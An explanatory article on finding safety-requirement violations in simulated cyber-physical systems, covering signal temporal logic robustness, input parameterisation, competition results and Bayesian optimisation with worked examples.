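# Bayesian optimisation and falsification for finding failures in cyber-physical systems, and why the failures found are often alike

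## What falsification is and how it scores a simulation

Falsification tests cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process, such as cars, aircraft and pacemakers. An engineer states a safety requirement, and a program searches in simulation for an input that makes the system violate it. That input, together with the behaviour it causes, is a counterexample. One simulation of a large model can take hours, so much of the research aims to find a counterexample in as few runs as possible. One approach, Bayesian optimisation, fits a fast-to-evaluate statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to choose the next run.

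### Searching instead of proving

A proof of safety would give more assurance than any number of tests. Formal verification tries to produce one from a mathematical description of the system. When it succeeds, it either finds a failure or shows that there is none, but often it cannot succeed. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, point out that for systems with continuous quantities, such as speed or temperature, automatically checking a model against a requirement is in most cases undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every instance. Large systems are also hard to verify because a proof has to cover every possible execution. In industry, there may be no equations to start from. Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, assume that engineers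 have only a simulator to analyse, which they describe as a common situation.

Falsification treats the system under test as a black box. The tester chooses an input, runs the simulator and records the output, without using the system's internal workings. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) also count a system as a black box if an engineer could inspect its workings but not reason through them, as with a neural network with millions of weights. They say the search is still hard, partly because a failure is usually a sequence of events over time, so the number of candidates becomes very large. They add that testers tend to apply these methods late in development, to mature systems whose remaining failures are very rare.

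A counterexample proves that the simulated system violates its requirement, and anyone with the simulator can rerun it, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that the system meets the requirement. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in the latest results of the yearly competition between falsification tools. One of the competition's requirements, AT1, limits the speed of a simulated car. Random sampling found no violation in ten runs of 1,500 simulations each. CRLFal, a tool based on reinforcement learning, used the same format of inputs and found a violation in all ten of its runs, after about 31 simulations on average.

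Those 15,000 clean runs do support a weaker claim, that violating inputs fill no more than about 0.02% of the input space. If they filled more, uniform sampling would have hit one with a probability above 95%. A set that small can still include a violation that any driver could produce by pressing one pedal, as it does for AT1. Khandait and colleagues encourage entrants to supply probabilistic guarantees with their results, since these matter most when a search finds nothing. Only one tool in the 2026 report has them.

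### The loop

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) proposes using a language model to do the searching, and works through AT1 step by step. The system under test is a model of a car with an automatic transmission, built in Simulink, a modelling environment many control engineers use. The car starts at rest and the simulation lasts 50 seconds.

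The search program first picks seven throttle values between 0 and 100 and three brake values between 0 and 325. An input generator spaces each set of values, called control points, evenly over the 50 seconds and draws a smooth curve through them. The simulator feeds both curves to the model and returns the car's speed, engine speed and gear over time. A monitor then compares this record with the requirement and computes a single number, the robustness, which is positive if the car met the requirement and negative if it did not. If the robustness is negative, the search stops and reports a counterexample. Otherwise, the search program adds the ten values and their robustness to its history and picks another ten.

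Other inputs fit the same scheme. Ramezani and colleagues mention a sine wave, for which the list of numbers would hold just an amplitude and a period. What separates one falsification method from another is mostly the step in which the program picks the next list. Written as mathematics, the task is to minimise

ρ(φ, M(x)),

where x is the list of numbers, M(x) is the behaviour that the simulator returns for it, φ is the requirement and ρ is the robustness.

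Any value below zero is enough, so the search does not need to find the minimum, and the usual tools stop at the first such value they reach. FlexiFal, another entrant in the 2026 competition, has a setting for the number of counterexamples to find, and its team set it to one. That is sensible in a contest that counts simulations up to the first success, but it means the standard results contain very little information about what later counterexamples would have looked like.

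### Signal temporal logic and robustness

The monitor needs a requirement with no room for interpretation. Most work on falsification writes requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its smallest statements are inequalities of the form h ≥ 0, where h is some quantity that one can compute from the signals at a given moment. "Speed is at most 120" becomes 120 − speed ≥ 0. Larger statements combine smaller ones, and each way of combining them has its own rule for robustness:

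| Statement | True at time t if | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | h is at least zero at t | the value of h at t |
| not φ | φ is false at t | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | both are true at t | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| always[a,b] φ | φ is true at every moment from t+a to t+b | the minimum robustness of φ over that stretch |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ is true at some moment from t+a to t+b | the maximum robustness of φ over that stretch |

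The formal definition derives the last two rows from STL's "until" operator. "And" takes the smaller value because a joint requirement is met only as strongly as its weaker part. "Always" is an "and" over every moment, so it also takes the minimum, while "eventually" requires the condition to hold at only one moment, so it takes the maximum. The robustness of a whole simulation is the value at time zero.

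A requirement from Corso and colleagues shows the rules working together. Two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and, at the same moment, less than 100 feet apart vertically:

always not (horizontal < 500 and vertical < 100).

Suppose that at some instant they are 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet vertically. The two inequalities inside the bracket score 500 − 450 = 50 and 100 − 130 = −30. "And" takes the smaller, −30, and "not" turns it into +30, so the pair is safe by 30 feet of height. If they were only 80 feet apart vertically, the inequalities would score 50 and 20, "and" would take the 20, and "not" would turn it into −20, a violation. "Always" then takes the lowest score over the whole flight.

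The time bounds in square brackets matter for testing. A finite simulation can refute the claim that a car will come within 10 feet of its destination in the next 100 seconds, but not the claim that it will reach its destination some day.

Donzé and Maler argued in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010) that a yes or no verdict discards what matters most about a physical quantity, since a signal just over a limit gets the same verdict as one far beyond it. The loss is worse for a search, because every simulation before the first violation would return the same "yes" and the program would have no reason to prefer one input to another. Robustness measures how close each simulation came to a violation, so the program can look for inputs that lower it. Its sign agrees with the verdict except at exactly zero, where conventions differ. Khandait and colleagues write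 AT1 with "less than 120" and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues with "at most 120", but the robustness is the same for both. Falsifiers avoid this ambiguity by requiring a value strictly below zero.

### The requirement AT1

In STL the speed requirement reads

always[0,20] (speed ≤ 120).

By the table, its robustness is the minimum of 120 − speed over the first 20 seconds, which equals 120 minus the peak speed in that period.

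Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare two inputs without braking. In one, the throttle is at 100 for the first three control points and 0 for the other four. The third control point is at about 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the throttle starts to fall a little over three seconds before the window closes. The car peaks at 119.6 within the window and scores about +0.4. In the other, the throttle stays at 100 throughout. The car reaches 120.2 at the 20-second mark and scores about −0.2, so AT1 is false.

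Fainekos and Pappas interpreted robustness as how much a signal can be disturbed before the verdict changes. If a speed curve has a robustness of +0.4, any other curve that stays within 0.4 of it at every instant also satisfies AT1. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, two signals both obey the rule that a drop below −10 must be followed within 2 time units by a rise above 10, but one only just does, and a little random noise is enough to make it violate the rule. Slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America give the robustness of the two signals as 5 and 0.5. For complicated formulas, the min-and-max calculation can understate the true distance to a violation, but it doesn't overstate it.

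The distance is between outputs, but a search changes inputs. The two AT1 inputs differ in four throttle values, each by the full range of 0 to 100, yet their robustness differs by about 0.6. Elsewhere, a tiny change in input may change the robustness greatly. Nested minima and maxima also make robustness a jagged function, sometimes with flat stretches that give the search no direction.

Robustness also ignores almost everything that happens in a simulation, because a minimum over time depends only on the worst instant. Donzé and Maler drew three signals that must become positive at some point before a deadline. One is positive for most of the period, another has a single short spike, and the third becomes positive just before the deadline. All three reach the same height, so they get the same robustness. Similarly, with the first AT1 input, the car goes past 120 shortly after the 20 seconds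 are up, but the score would be the same if it never had. Donzé and Maler proposed a companion measure, time robustness, for how far events could shift in time before the verdict changed, but the min-and-max version remains the standard one in falsification. Two violations that come about in completely different ways can therefore both score −0.2, and a program that uses only the scores cannot distinguish them.

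### Where the method came from

Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL in 2004, before it was used in falsification. They designed it for monitoring, which meant checking whether a recorded signal satisfied a formula, with only a yes or no as the result. Fainekos and Pappas introduced the numerical score for a closely related language, metric temporal logic, in conference papers from 2006 and a full article in 2009. Donzé and Maler restated the score for STL and added the measures of time.

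Once simulations had a robustness score, researchers could search for inputs that lowered it. Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2010), in *Monte-carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems*, used random sampling biased towards inputs with low robustness. Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *S-TaLiRo*, presented a public toolbox of that name for Matlab, the program that Simulink belongs to. They demonstrated it on a heating system with ten rooms and four heaters, in which no room may drop below its own minimum temperature. The tool varied ten starting temperatures and one input signal with four control points, and it found a counterexample with a robustness of −0.429. If S-TaLiRo ran out of time, it returned the least robust simulation it had found, since a near miss might still be useful to the developer. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues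 (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, reported that search guided by robustness falsified requirements more consistently than uniform sampling did.

The other long-lived tool is Breach, which Donzé published in 2010. At first it computed robustness but, as Annapureddy and colleagues noted, could not falsify requirements on arbitrary Simulink models. Verimag, its home laboratory, now lists falsification among the tool's uses. None of this early work relied on Bayesian optimisation. S-TaLiRo offered Monte Carlo sampling and ant colony optimisation, which is modelled on how ants find short paths to food.

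### One counterexample or many

Any of these tools could give the engineer one failing simulation, which is enough to show that a requirement is false. But Corso and colleagues also want falsification to uncover unknown failure modes and map out where the system can operate safely. They describe two related tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures occur, and a single counterexample helps little with either. An engineer who repairs only that one failure may also leave others in place that have a different cause.

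Letting the search continue until it has fifty counterexamples may not help much, as AT1 shows. The last two throttle values apply at about 42 and 50 seconds, so they cannot affect the first 20 seconds. By changing only those two values, a program could produce any number of "different" counterexamples, all of them a car at full throttle from a standing start. This would not be much of a fault in the search, because full throttle with no braking exceeds the limit by only 0.2, so there is presumably no very different way to break AT1. But a car can fail a requirement such as "never hit a pedestrian" in many ways, and near-identical failures there would mean that the search had missed something. How different are the failures that Bayesian optimisation finds, and when they are alike, is the cause the search, the inputs it was allowed to try, or the system itself?

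## How a scenario becomes a fixed list of bounded numbers

The parameterisation is the rule that turns a fixed list of bounded numbers into a full input. A search can only return inputs that this rule can produce. The tester chooses the rule before the first simulation, so any limit it puts on the variety of failures is set before Bayesian optimisation starts.

### Control points, interpolation and ranges

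A throttle pedal has a position at every instant of a run, and no program can choose infinitely many values. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (2019), which presents the tool ARIsTEO, describes each input signal by a number of control points, a range for their values, and a function that interpolates between them. The tester fixes all three before the search, which varies only the values at the control points.

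The interpolation function can change the test a great deal. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) uses the same ten control points for the automatic-transmission car as Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, but holds each value constant until the next. A throttle list that begins 100, 0 then means the driver lifts off the pedal instantly. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues join the values with a smooth curve called pchip, so the same list means the driver eases off over about eight seconds. Pchip is made of cubic pieces that never overshoot the values they join, so a list inside the ranges always gives a signal inside the ranges.

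Control points are usually evenly spaced in time, but their times can vary too. The method in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) starts with constant signals and adds control points one by one if it finds no counterexample. Each new point adds two numbers, a time and a value, so the method adds points sparingly.

Some tests need no signal. In the F-16 benchmark of ARCH-COMP, the yearly falsification competition, a test consists of three numbers: the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. The search chooses them, and a controller then steers the aircraft to avoid hitting the ground.

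### From a sentence to a concrete scenario

A traffic situation has road users and manoeuvres as well as signals, so it takes more steps to encode. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three levels of description. A functional scenario is written in words. The paper's example is a car driving behind a truck around a motorway bend, both in the right-hand lane. A logical scenario replaces the words with variables and gives each a range. A concrete scenario has one value for every variable, and a simulator can run it. Falsification usually starts from a logical scenario and searches for a concrete one in which the system fails.

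Schütt, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of Scenario Exploration to Find New Scenarios*, applied Bayesian optimisation to a crossroads. The car under test turns right while a pedestrian crosses, with a truck and a second car nearby. Their logical scenario has three ranges:

| Variable | Range | Values tried on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's wait before crossing | 0 to 7 seconds | 50 |
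| Starting position of the car under test | about 28 to 78 metres along its road | 250 |
| Top speed of the second car | 12.5 to 30 metres per second | 50 |

The full grid has 50 × 250 × 50 = 625,000 concrete scenarios. At about 30 seconds each, they would take 217 days on one machine. Bayesian optimisation ran about 430 scenarios. It minimised measures such as the distance between the car and the pedestrian rather than STL robustness, but the encoding works the same way.

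The search can't add a cyclist, because no number in this list stands for one. It also can't send the truck down another road, make the pedestrian turn back halfway, or let the car drive on to the next junction. In the notation of *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), a search inside a logical scenario L can return only members of C_L, the set of concrete scenarios that L allows.

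A fixed list of numbers can still represent some changes in the order of events. For example, the car's starting position and the pedestrian's wait together decide who reaches the crossing first. In a second version, where the car turns left, the search by Schütt and colleagues found two separate groups of critical runs. One was a band of near-collisions when the car started at around 70 metres, and the other appeared at a wait of about 2 seconds, when the truck interfered. A logical scenario with three numbers can therefore contain more than one kind of danger.

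Even a list of three numbers may include one that doesn't affect the outcome. In the right turn, where the second car never crosses the path of the car under test, the second car's speed made no visible difference. Two runs can differ widely in that speed even though the same thing happens to the pedestrian.

### Why the runs are short

For input signals, the length of the list is the number of signals times the number of control points in each. The chasing-cars benchmark has five cars, and the search controls the throttle and brake of the first. In the competition's fixed format, both signals take a new value every 5 seconds for 100 seconds, which gives 2 × 20 = 40 numbers. A ten-minute drive at the same spacing would need 2 × 120 = 240 numbers.

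The number of possible tests grows much faster than the length of the list. Even if each pedal could only be fully pressed or fully released, the 100-second drive would have 2^40 versions, about a trillion, and the ten-minute drive would have 2^240, a 73-digit number. No search tries them all, but each extra number in the list is another value the search may have to get right.

Each simulation also takes longer to compute. A ten-minute run has six times as many time steps as a 100-second run, so if computing time rises in proportion, the time needed for 1,500 short runs would allow only 250 long ones. The tester would have to set six times as many numbers with a sixth of the runs.

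A tester can keep the list short by spacing the control points further apart, but this excludes brief actions. If each value lasted 30 seconds, twenty values per pedal would cover ten minutes, and no list could represent a driver who brakes hard for three seconds and then accelerates again.

The runs are short. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives horizons from 10 seconds for a pacemaker controller to 100 seconds for the chasing cars, with the other six models between 15 and 51. The horizons follow closely from the requirements, so the computing time needed for the search is not the only reason they are short. For example, the transmission model's gear requirements concern at most the first 32.6 seconds of a run, and its horizon is 33 seconds. A fault that takes ten minutes to build up, such as brakes overheating on a long descent, would not appear in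 any of these tests.

### The same requirement in two formats

The competition has two sets of rules for inputs, so one can see how much the encoding matters. In the free category, teams choose their own parameterisation, but the signals must stay in range and be continuous except for isolated jumps. In the constrained category, every team uses a set format, typically a signal that holds each value for a fixed time and then jumps to the next.

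Four requirements on the transmission model, AT51 to AT54, have the same form and differ only in the gear. If the car shifts into the gear during the first 30 seconds, it must stay there for 2.5 seconds. Random search, which learns nothing from one run to the next, gave these results with a limit of 1,500 simulations per run:

| Requirement | Free: successful runs | Free: mean simulations | Constrained: successful runs | Constrained: mean simulations |
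|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT51 (first gear) | 1 of 10 | 923 | 10 of 10 | 20.5 |
| AT52 (second gear) | 10 of 10 | 4.1 | 10 of 10 | 74.1 |
| AT53 (third gear) | 10 of 10 | 18.6 | 10 of 10 | 1.5 |
| AT54 (fourth gear) | 3 of 10 | 932 | 10 of 10 | 47.9 |

The means count only successful runs, so they understate the change in AT51. With the nine failed runs included, random search needed over 14,000 simulations to find one violation in the free category. In the constrained category, with the same car and requirement, about one simulation in 20 produced a violation. AT52, by contrast, became about 18 times harder to falsify in the constrained category. The 2026 report by Khandait and colleagues repeats these random-search figures.

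The free rules permit jumps, so the constrained counterexamples to AT51 are legal in the free category as well, and the FlexiFal team copied its constrained results across. AT51's greater difficulty in the free category must therefore come from the signals that the testers chose to generate. The 2025 report doesn't state which signals random search used, but Ψ-TaLiRo, a toolbox that several of the organisers develop, used smooth pchip curves in the free category and steps in the constrained one. Its Bayesian optimiser showed the same reversal as random search, so a better way of choosing the next test did not make up for an unsuitable format. The optimiser never falsified AT51 with curves and always did with steps, while AT52 took an average of 6.3 simulations with curves and 67.8 with steps.

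ATheNA, an entrant that lets engineers add their own hints to the score, provides a clue to the cause. Its team studied the model and, for AT51, steered the first three throttle values towards 35, 0 and 50 per cent, with the brake pressed hard. This pattern probably works best when the pedals can move suddenly, and they rarely do on a smooth curve with eight seconds between throttle values. For AT52, the hint was only to keep the throttle high for the first eight seconds, which doesn't explain why steps make that requirement harder. The two formats may also have had different numbers of control points.

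Other results only partly support the explanation. Random search struggled on two requirements in the free category, AT51 and AT54. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, whose language model also used pchip curves, found no violation of either within 100 simulations per run. But FReaK, another 2025 entrant, falsified both in all ten of its free runs. Its team reports using both pchip and step interpolation but does not say which it used for these results.

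Khandait and colleagues also report estimates of how much of the input space violates each requirement, from a method called Part-X. For AT51, the estimated share rises from zero with curves to between 22% and 59% with steps. For AT52, it falls from between 18% and 90% with curves to zero with steps. Random search shows changes in the same directions, but the sizes of the estimates are doubtful. Random search violated AT52 about once in 74 tries in the constrained format, so the true share there can't be zero.

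### Pulses, sine waves and coverage

If the format matters this much, a tester would like to know which one to use. A group at Chalmers University of Technology and the company Decyphir compared several. Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues (2024), in *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification*, describe the usual choice of control points and interpolation as often arbitrary. They tested three families of signals, each with up to five numbers per signal:

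- A pulse switches repeatedly between a low and a high value. Its numbers are the two values, the period, the width of each pulse and an initial delay.
- A sine wave has a low and a high value, a frequency, a delay and a rate at which the wave grows or dies away.
- A piecewise signal has three values and two times that separate them, with steps, straight lines or pchip curves in between.

With pulses and sine waves, the length of the list doesn't depend on the length of the run. Five numbers describe a pulse whether the run lasts 30 seconds or ten minutes. But the signal repeats, so a long run contains more of the same pattern and no new sequence of events.

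Ramezani and colleagues first measured how much of the possible input each family covered. They measured coverage of space and time by dividing the time axis and the range of values into a grid and calculating the share of cells that at least one signal passed through. They measured coverage of frequencies with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into the frequencies that make it up, and calculated the share of frequency cells with a significant component. Both scores depend on the grid, and going from 10 to 20 cells per dimension can halve the score for the same signals.

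With up to 1,000 random signals, sine waves had the best coverage of both space-time and frequency. Piecewise signals covered space and time well but never covered more than 10% of the frequencies, and pulses were average on both measures.

The ranking changed when Ramezani and colleagues used the signals to look for failures. They tested 44 requirements, running each search five times with up to 1,000 simulations per run. With five numbers per signal, sine waves falsified at most 40 of the requirements under any of the four search methods. Piecewise signals with steps reached 43 despite their poor frequency coverage. Pulses falsified all 44 at least once when the search used TuRBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation. Ramezani and colleagues suggest that sine waves are too regular, since the inputs that cause failures tend to change abruptly. They also point out that failures tend to cluster,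 so a set of tests can cover most of the space and still miss them. High coverage of inputs is therefore weak evidence that a search has found the different ways a system fails.

Pulses with one adjustable number per signal, the width, were enough to falsify 33 of the 44 benchmark requirements. Adding more adjustable numbers sometimes made falsification harder. When only the width could vary, all four search methods falsified CC4, a chasing-cars requirement, in every run. When all five numbers could vary, two of the methods never falsified it, and the other two did so in 60% and 40% of their runs.

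In this comparison, only pulses falsified the requirement on a steam condenser, whose pressure must stay within a narrow band. TuRBO falsified it in all five runs with three adjustable numbers and in three of five runs with five. An earlier method based on optimal control had already found a counterexample, an input that switches back and forth between its extremes, and the group designed the pulse generator with it in mind. The right format can therefore make a hard failure reachable, but a tester facing a new system wouldn't know that format in advance.

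### The case for fixed ranges

A counterexample is of little use if its input could never occur, so there is good reason to restrict what the search can try. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (2020) makes this point about inputs that break known constraints, and proposes three ways to build such constraints into the search. Setting a range for each number excludes some unrealistic inputs, but it can't exclude a combination of values that are each within range. In the transmission benchmark, for example, each pedal has its own range, and the rules explicitly let a test press the throttle and the brake at the same time.

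Ranges also make results comparable. The competition's organisers check that every reported input lies within them. In one fuel-control benchmark, the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees, and the checker rejected some valid inputs from ARIsTEO and ATheNA because their values had been rounded up to 61.2 in the results file. The free category relies instead on an agreement that parameterisations should be "reasonable", which the organisers judge by common sense. Given the reversal in AT51 and AT52, a comparison between two search methods means little unless both use the same format.

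For vehicles, the ranges also serve a legal and engineering purpose. Menzel and colleagues argue that the technical safety requirements define the parameter ranges in which a system has to work, so testers must cover those ranges. A failure outside them may be real without showing whether the system meets its specification. Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023), in *Exploring the Range of Possible Outcomes by means of Logical Scenario Analysis*, cite EU regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles, which requires a minimum set of traffic scenarios where they are relevant to the system's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is designed to drive). *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that used a UN regulation to specify logical scenarios for a lane-keeping system.

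A test programme can use more than one logical scenario. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers can record a motorway drive, pick out the concrete scenarios in it and assign each one to a logical scenario whose ranges it fits. If none fits, they create a new logical scenario. Engineers can add a cyclist to the tests this way, but they have to do so before the search begins.

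## How Bayesian optimisation chooses the next simulation

Once the tester has fixed the format, a test is a list of n bounded numbers. To choose the next list, Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate to the robustness values of all the earlier ones. The surrogate is a fast model that predicts the robustness of untried lists. An acquisition function then scores untried lists by how useful they would be to simulate. This extra computation is worthwhile when a simulation takes far longer than fitting the surrogate.

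### The loop, step by step

Ramezani and colleagues set out the standard procedure for falsification:

1. Draw some lists at random from the allowed ranges and simulate them. If one violates the requirement, stop.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, the usual surrogate, to all the lists and robustness values so far.
3. Find the list with the best acquisition score.
4. Simulate that list and stop if it violates the requirement. Otherwise, add the result to the data and go back to step 2, until the simulation budget runs out.

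Step 3 is an optimisation problem over the same ranges as the original one. It is much easier because the score is a formula, which the program can evaluate thousands of times without running the simulator.

Ramezani and colleagues started their experiments with 2n random lists, which is 6 for the F-16 benchmark (three numbers per list) and 80 for the chasing cars in the fixed format (40 numbers per list). The random start can matter a lot when interpreting the results. On CC2, a chasing-cars requirement with 40 numbers, plain Bayesian optimisation found a violation in all 20 runs, after an average of 6 simulations. That is fewer than the 80 initial lists, so either the random lists already contained a violation and the surrogate played no part, or the count leaves those lists out.

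### What a Gaussian process predicts

A Gaussian process treats the unknown robustness at every input as a random quantity. It assumes that the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several quantities at once. Two functions define it. The prior mean m is the robustness expected before any simulation, usually a constant. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the robustness at x and at x′, which determines how far a surprising result at one input shifts the prediction at the other. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel

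k(x, x′) = exp(−d² / 2l²),

where d is the distance between the two inputs and l is the length scale. The kernel is 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. A simulation therefore affects predictions nearby and has almost no effect a few length scales away.

Suppose the program has simulated N inputs and collected their robustness values in a column y. Let K be the N × N table of kernel values between every pair of those inputs, and k(x) the column of kernel values between a new input x and each old one. The posterior, meaning the distribution once the data are taken into account, is again normal at every x, with mean and variance

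μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x).

The posterior mean at an input is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences between the observed values y and the prior mean m. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus an amount that, for a given kernel, depends on how close the earlier simulations were to that input, not on the values they returned.

These formulas suit a simulator that always gives the same output for the same input, so the surrogate matches each past result exactly and has zero uncertainty at the inputs already simulated. If the simulator is noisy, the program adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K.

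### A worked example

Suppose a system's input is a single number x between 0 and 1. Two simulations gave a robustness of 1.0 at x = 0 and 0.2 at x = 1, so neither run violated the requirement. The prior mean is 0.6, and the kernel is Gaussian with a length scale of 0.5, which gives exp(−2d²) for two inputs a distance d apart.

At x = 0.5, the two past inputs are equally far away and get equal weights. Their surprises, +0.4 and −0.4, cancel out, and the prediction stays at 0.600. At x = 0.8, the kernel values are 0.278 for the run at 0 and 0.923 for the run at 1, and multiplying by K⁻¹ turns them into weights of 0.156 and 0.902. This gives

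μ(0.8) = 0.6 + 0.156 × 0.4 − 0.902 × 0.4 = 0.302

σ²(0.8) = 1 − (0.156 × 0.278 + 0.902 × 0.923) = 0.124.

The standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance, 0.352. The same calculation at x = 0.5 gives 0.593. The input 0.8 therefore looks closer to a violation, while 0.5 is more uncertain.

Even with the same two runs, these numbers depend heavily on the length scale. With a length scale of 0.5, the surrogate's probability that x = 0.5 violates the requirement is about 16%. With a length scale of 0.1, the runs have practically no effect at the midpoint, and the probability is 27%. With a length scale of 1, the runs leave so little uncertainty there that the probability drops to 0.03%.

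The program normally estimates the length scale from the simulations. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* uses the common method of choosing the settings that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability density that the Gaussian process assigns to the observed values. Two runs would be far too few for this estimate, which is one reason to begin with a batch of random runs.

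The type of kernel matters too. Curves drawn with the Gaussian kernel are very smooth, but robustness often has kinks and jumps. *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Sabato and Kong, 2016) also used the Matérn kernel, which has an extra parameter for roughness. In the tests of the 2017 active-learning work, a neural network kernel performed better than the Gaussian kernel.

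### Four acquisition functions

An acquisition function must balance exploitation (simulating where the surrogate predicts low robustness) against exploration (simulating where the surrogate is uncertain). The four common acquisition functions do this differently.

**Lower confidence bound.** The program simulates the input with the lowest value of

μ(x) − βσ(x),

where β ≥ 0 sets the amount of exploration. With β = 1, the example scores 0.01 at x = 0.5 and −0.05 at x = 0.8, so the program picks 0.8. With β = 2, the scores are −0.59 and −0.40, and it picks 0.5. The choice switches at a β of about 1.24. Ramezani and colleagues used a β that grows with the number of simulations j, √(0.125 log(2j + 1)). It rises from 0.37 at the first simulation to 0.97 at the thousandth, so on this example it would never be large enough to pick 0.5. Work on maximisation uses the mirror image of this rule, the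 upper confidence bound, and the method is often called GP-UCB for that reason.

**Probability of improvement.** The program picks a target τ and simulates the input most likely to fall below it. That probability is

Φ((τ − μ(x)) / σ(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With τ = 0, it is the probability of a violation, which is 16% at x = 0.5 and 20% at x = 0.8.

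**Expected improvement.** Probability of improvement counts a tiny gain the same as a large one. Expected improvement is the average amount by which the new result would beat the lowest robustness so far, b, counting a worse result as zero:

(b − μ(x)) Φ(z) + σ(x) g(z), with z = (b − μ(x)) / σ(x),

where g is the density of the standard normal distribution. In the example b is 0.2, and the expected improvement is 0.089 at x = 0.5 and 0.095 at x = 0.8, nearly a tie.

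**Thompson sampling** draws one random curve from the posterior, treats it as the true robustness function, and simulates the input where the curve is lowest. It has no exploration setting because the curves vary more in uncertain regions, so some draws are lowest there by chance. If the only inputs available were 0.5 and 0.8, it would choose 0.8 about 84% of the time.

### Seeking a violation or the minimum

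Bayesian optimisation was developed to find the lowest point of a function, but a falsifier needs only a point below zero. This changes which input is worth simulating. The table adds a third candidate to the example, x = 0.95, right next to the best run so far.

| | x = 0.5 | x = 0.8 | x = 0.95 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted robustness | 0.600 | 0.302 | 0.216 | |
| Standard deviation | 0.593 | 0.352 | 0.095 | |
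| Mean minus one deviation | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| Mean minus two deviations | −0.59 | −0.40 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Expected improvement on 0.2 | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.031 | 0.8 |
| Chance of beating 0.2 | 25% | 39% | 43% | 0.95 |
| Chance of a violation | 16% | 20% | 1% | 0.8 |

When the goal is to find a minimum, testers usually set the target for probability of improvement to the best value so far, here 0.2. The rule then favours x = 0.95, where the result will probably be slightly above or below 0.2 and has almost no chance of being a counterexample. Even closer to x = 1, the chance of beating 0.2 rises to about 45% while the chance of a violation approaches zero. A search like this could use many simulations for tiny gains. Setting the target to zero avoids this, and the best input is then near 0.7, where the chance of a violation is about 21%.

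Rules that reward depth can make the opposite mistake, passing over a near-certain violation for a less likely one that could be larger. Suppose the best run still has a robustness of 0.2 and a later surrogate offers two candidates. The first has a predicted robustness of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so a violation is about 98% likely. The second has a prediction of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, so a violation is only 40% likely. Expected improvement is 0.30 for the first and 0.66 for the second, so the program would choose the second. The lower confidence bound with β = 1 would do the same. This is reasonable if the engineer wants the worst case, but wasteful if any violation will do.

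The target can also be below zero. Ramezani and colleagues tried τ = −1 as well as τ = 0. In the example, the chance of falling below −1 is 0.35% at x = 0.5 and 0.01% at x = 0.8, so the lower target switches the choice to x = 0.5, the more uncertain input. A lower target therefore leads to more exploration. Unless the tester rescales the robustness first, how much more depends on the units, because −1 is a noticeable margin for a car's speed in miles per hour but a negligible one for an engine speed in revolutions per minute.

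*An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* treats falsification as finding inputs with robustness below zero, rather than finding the minimum. At each step, its program spreads a batch of candidates evenly over the input ranges and calculates each one's probability of violation. It then picks one at random, with chances proportional to those probabilities, whereas the usual rule always picks the highest. If the inputs 0.5 and 0.8 were the only candidates, it would simulate 0.8 about 56% of the time. The user sets how many counterexamples to collect before the search stops. Once the search has found one, inputs close to it also tend to have a high probability of violation, which affects how varied the later counterexamples are.

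Some problems do require the minimum. Akella, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization*, wanted to use simulator tests to obtain a guarantee for a real Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing vehicle. They used expected improvement to look for h*, the lowest robustness over all the test conditions they considered.

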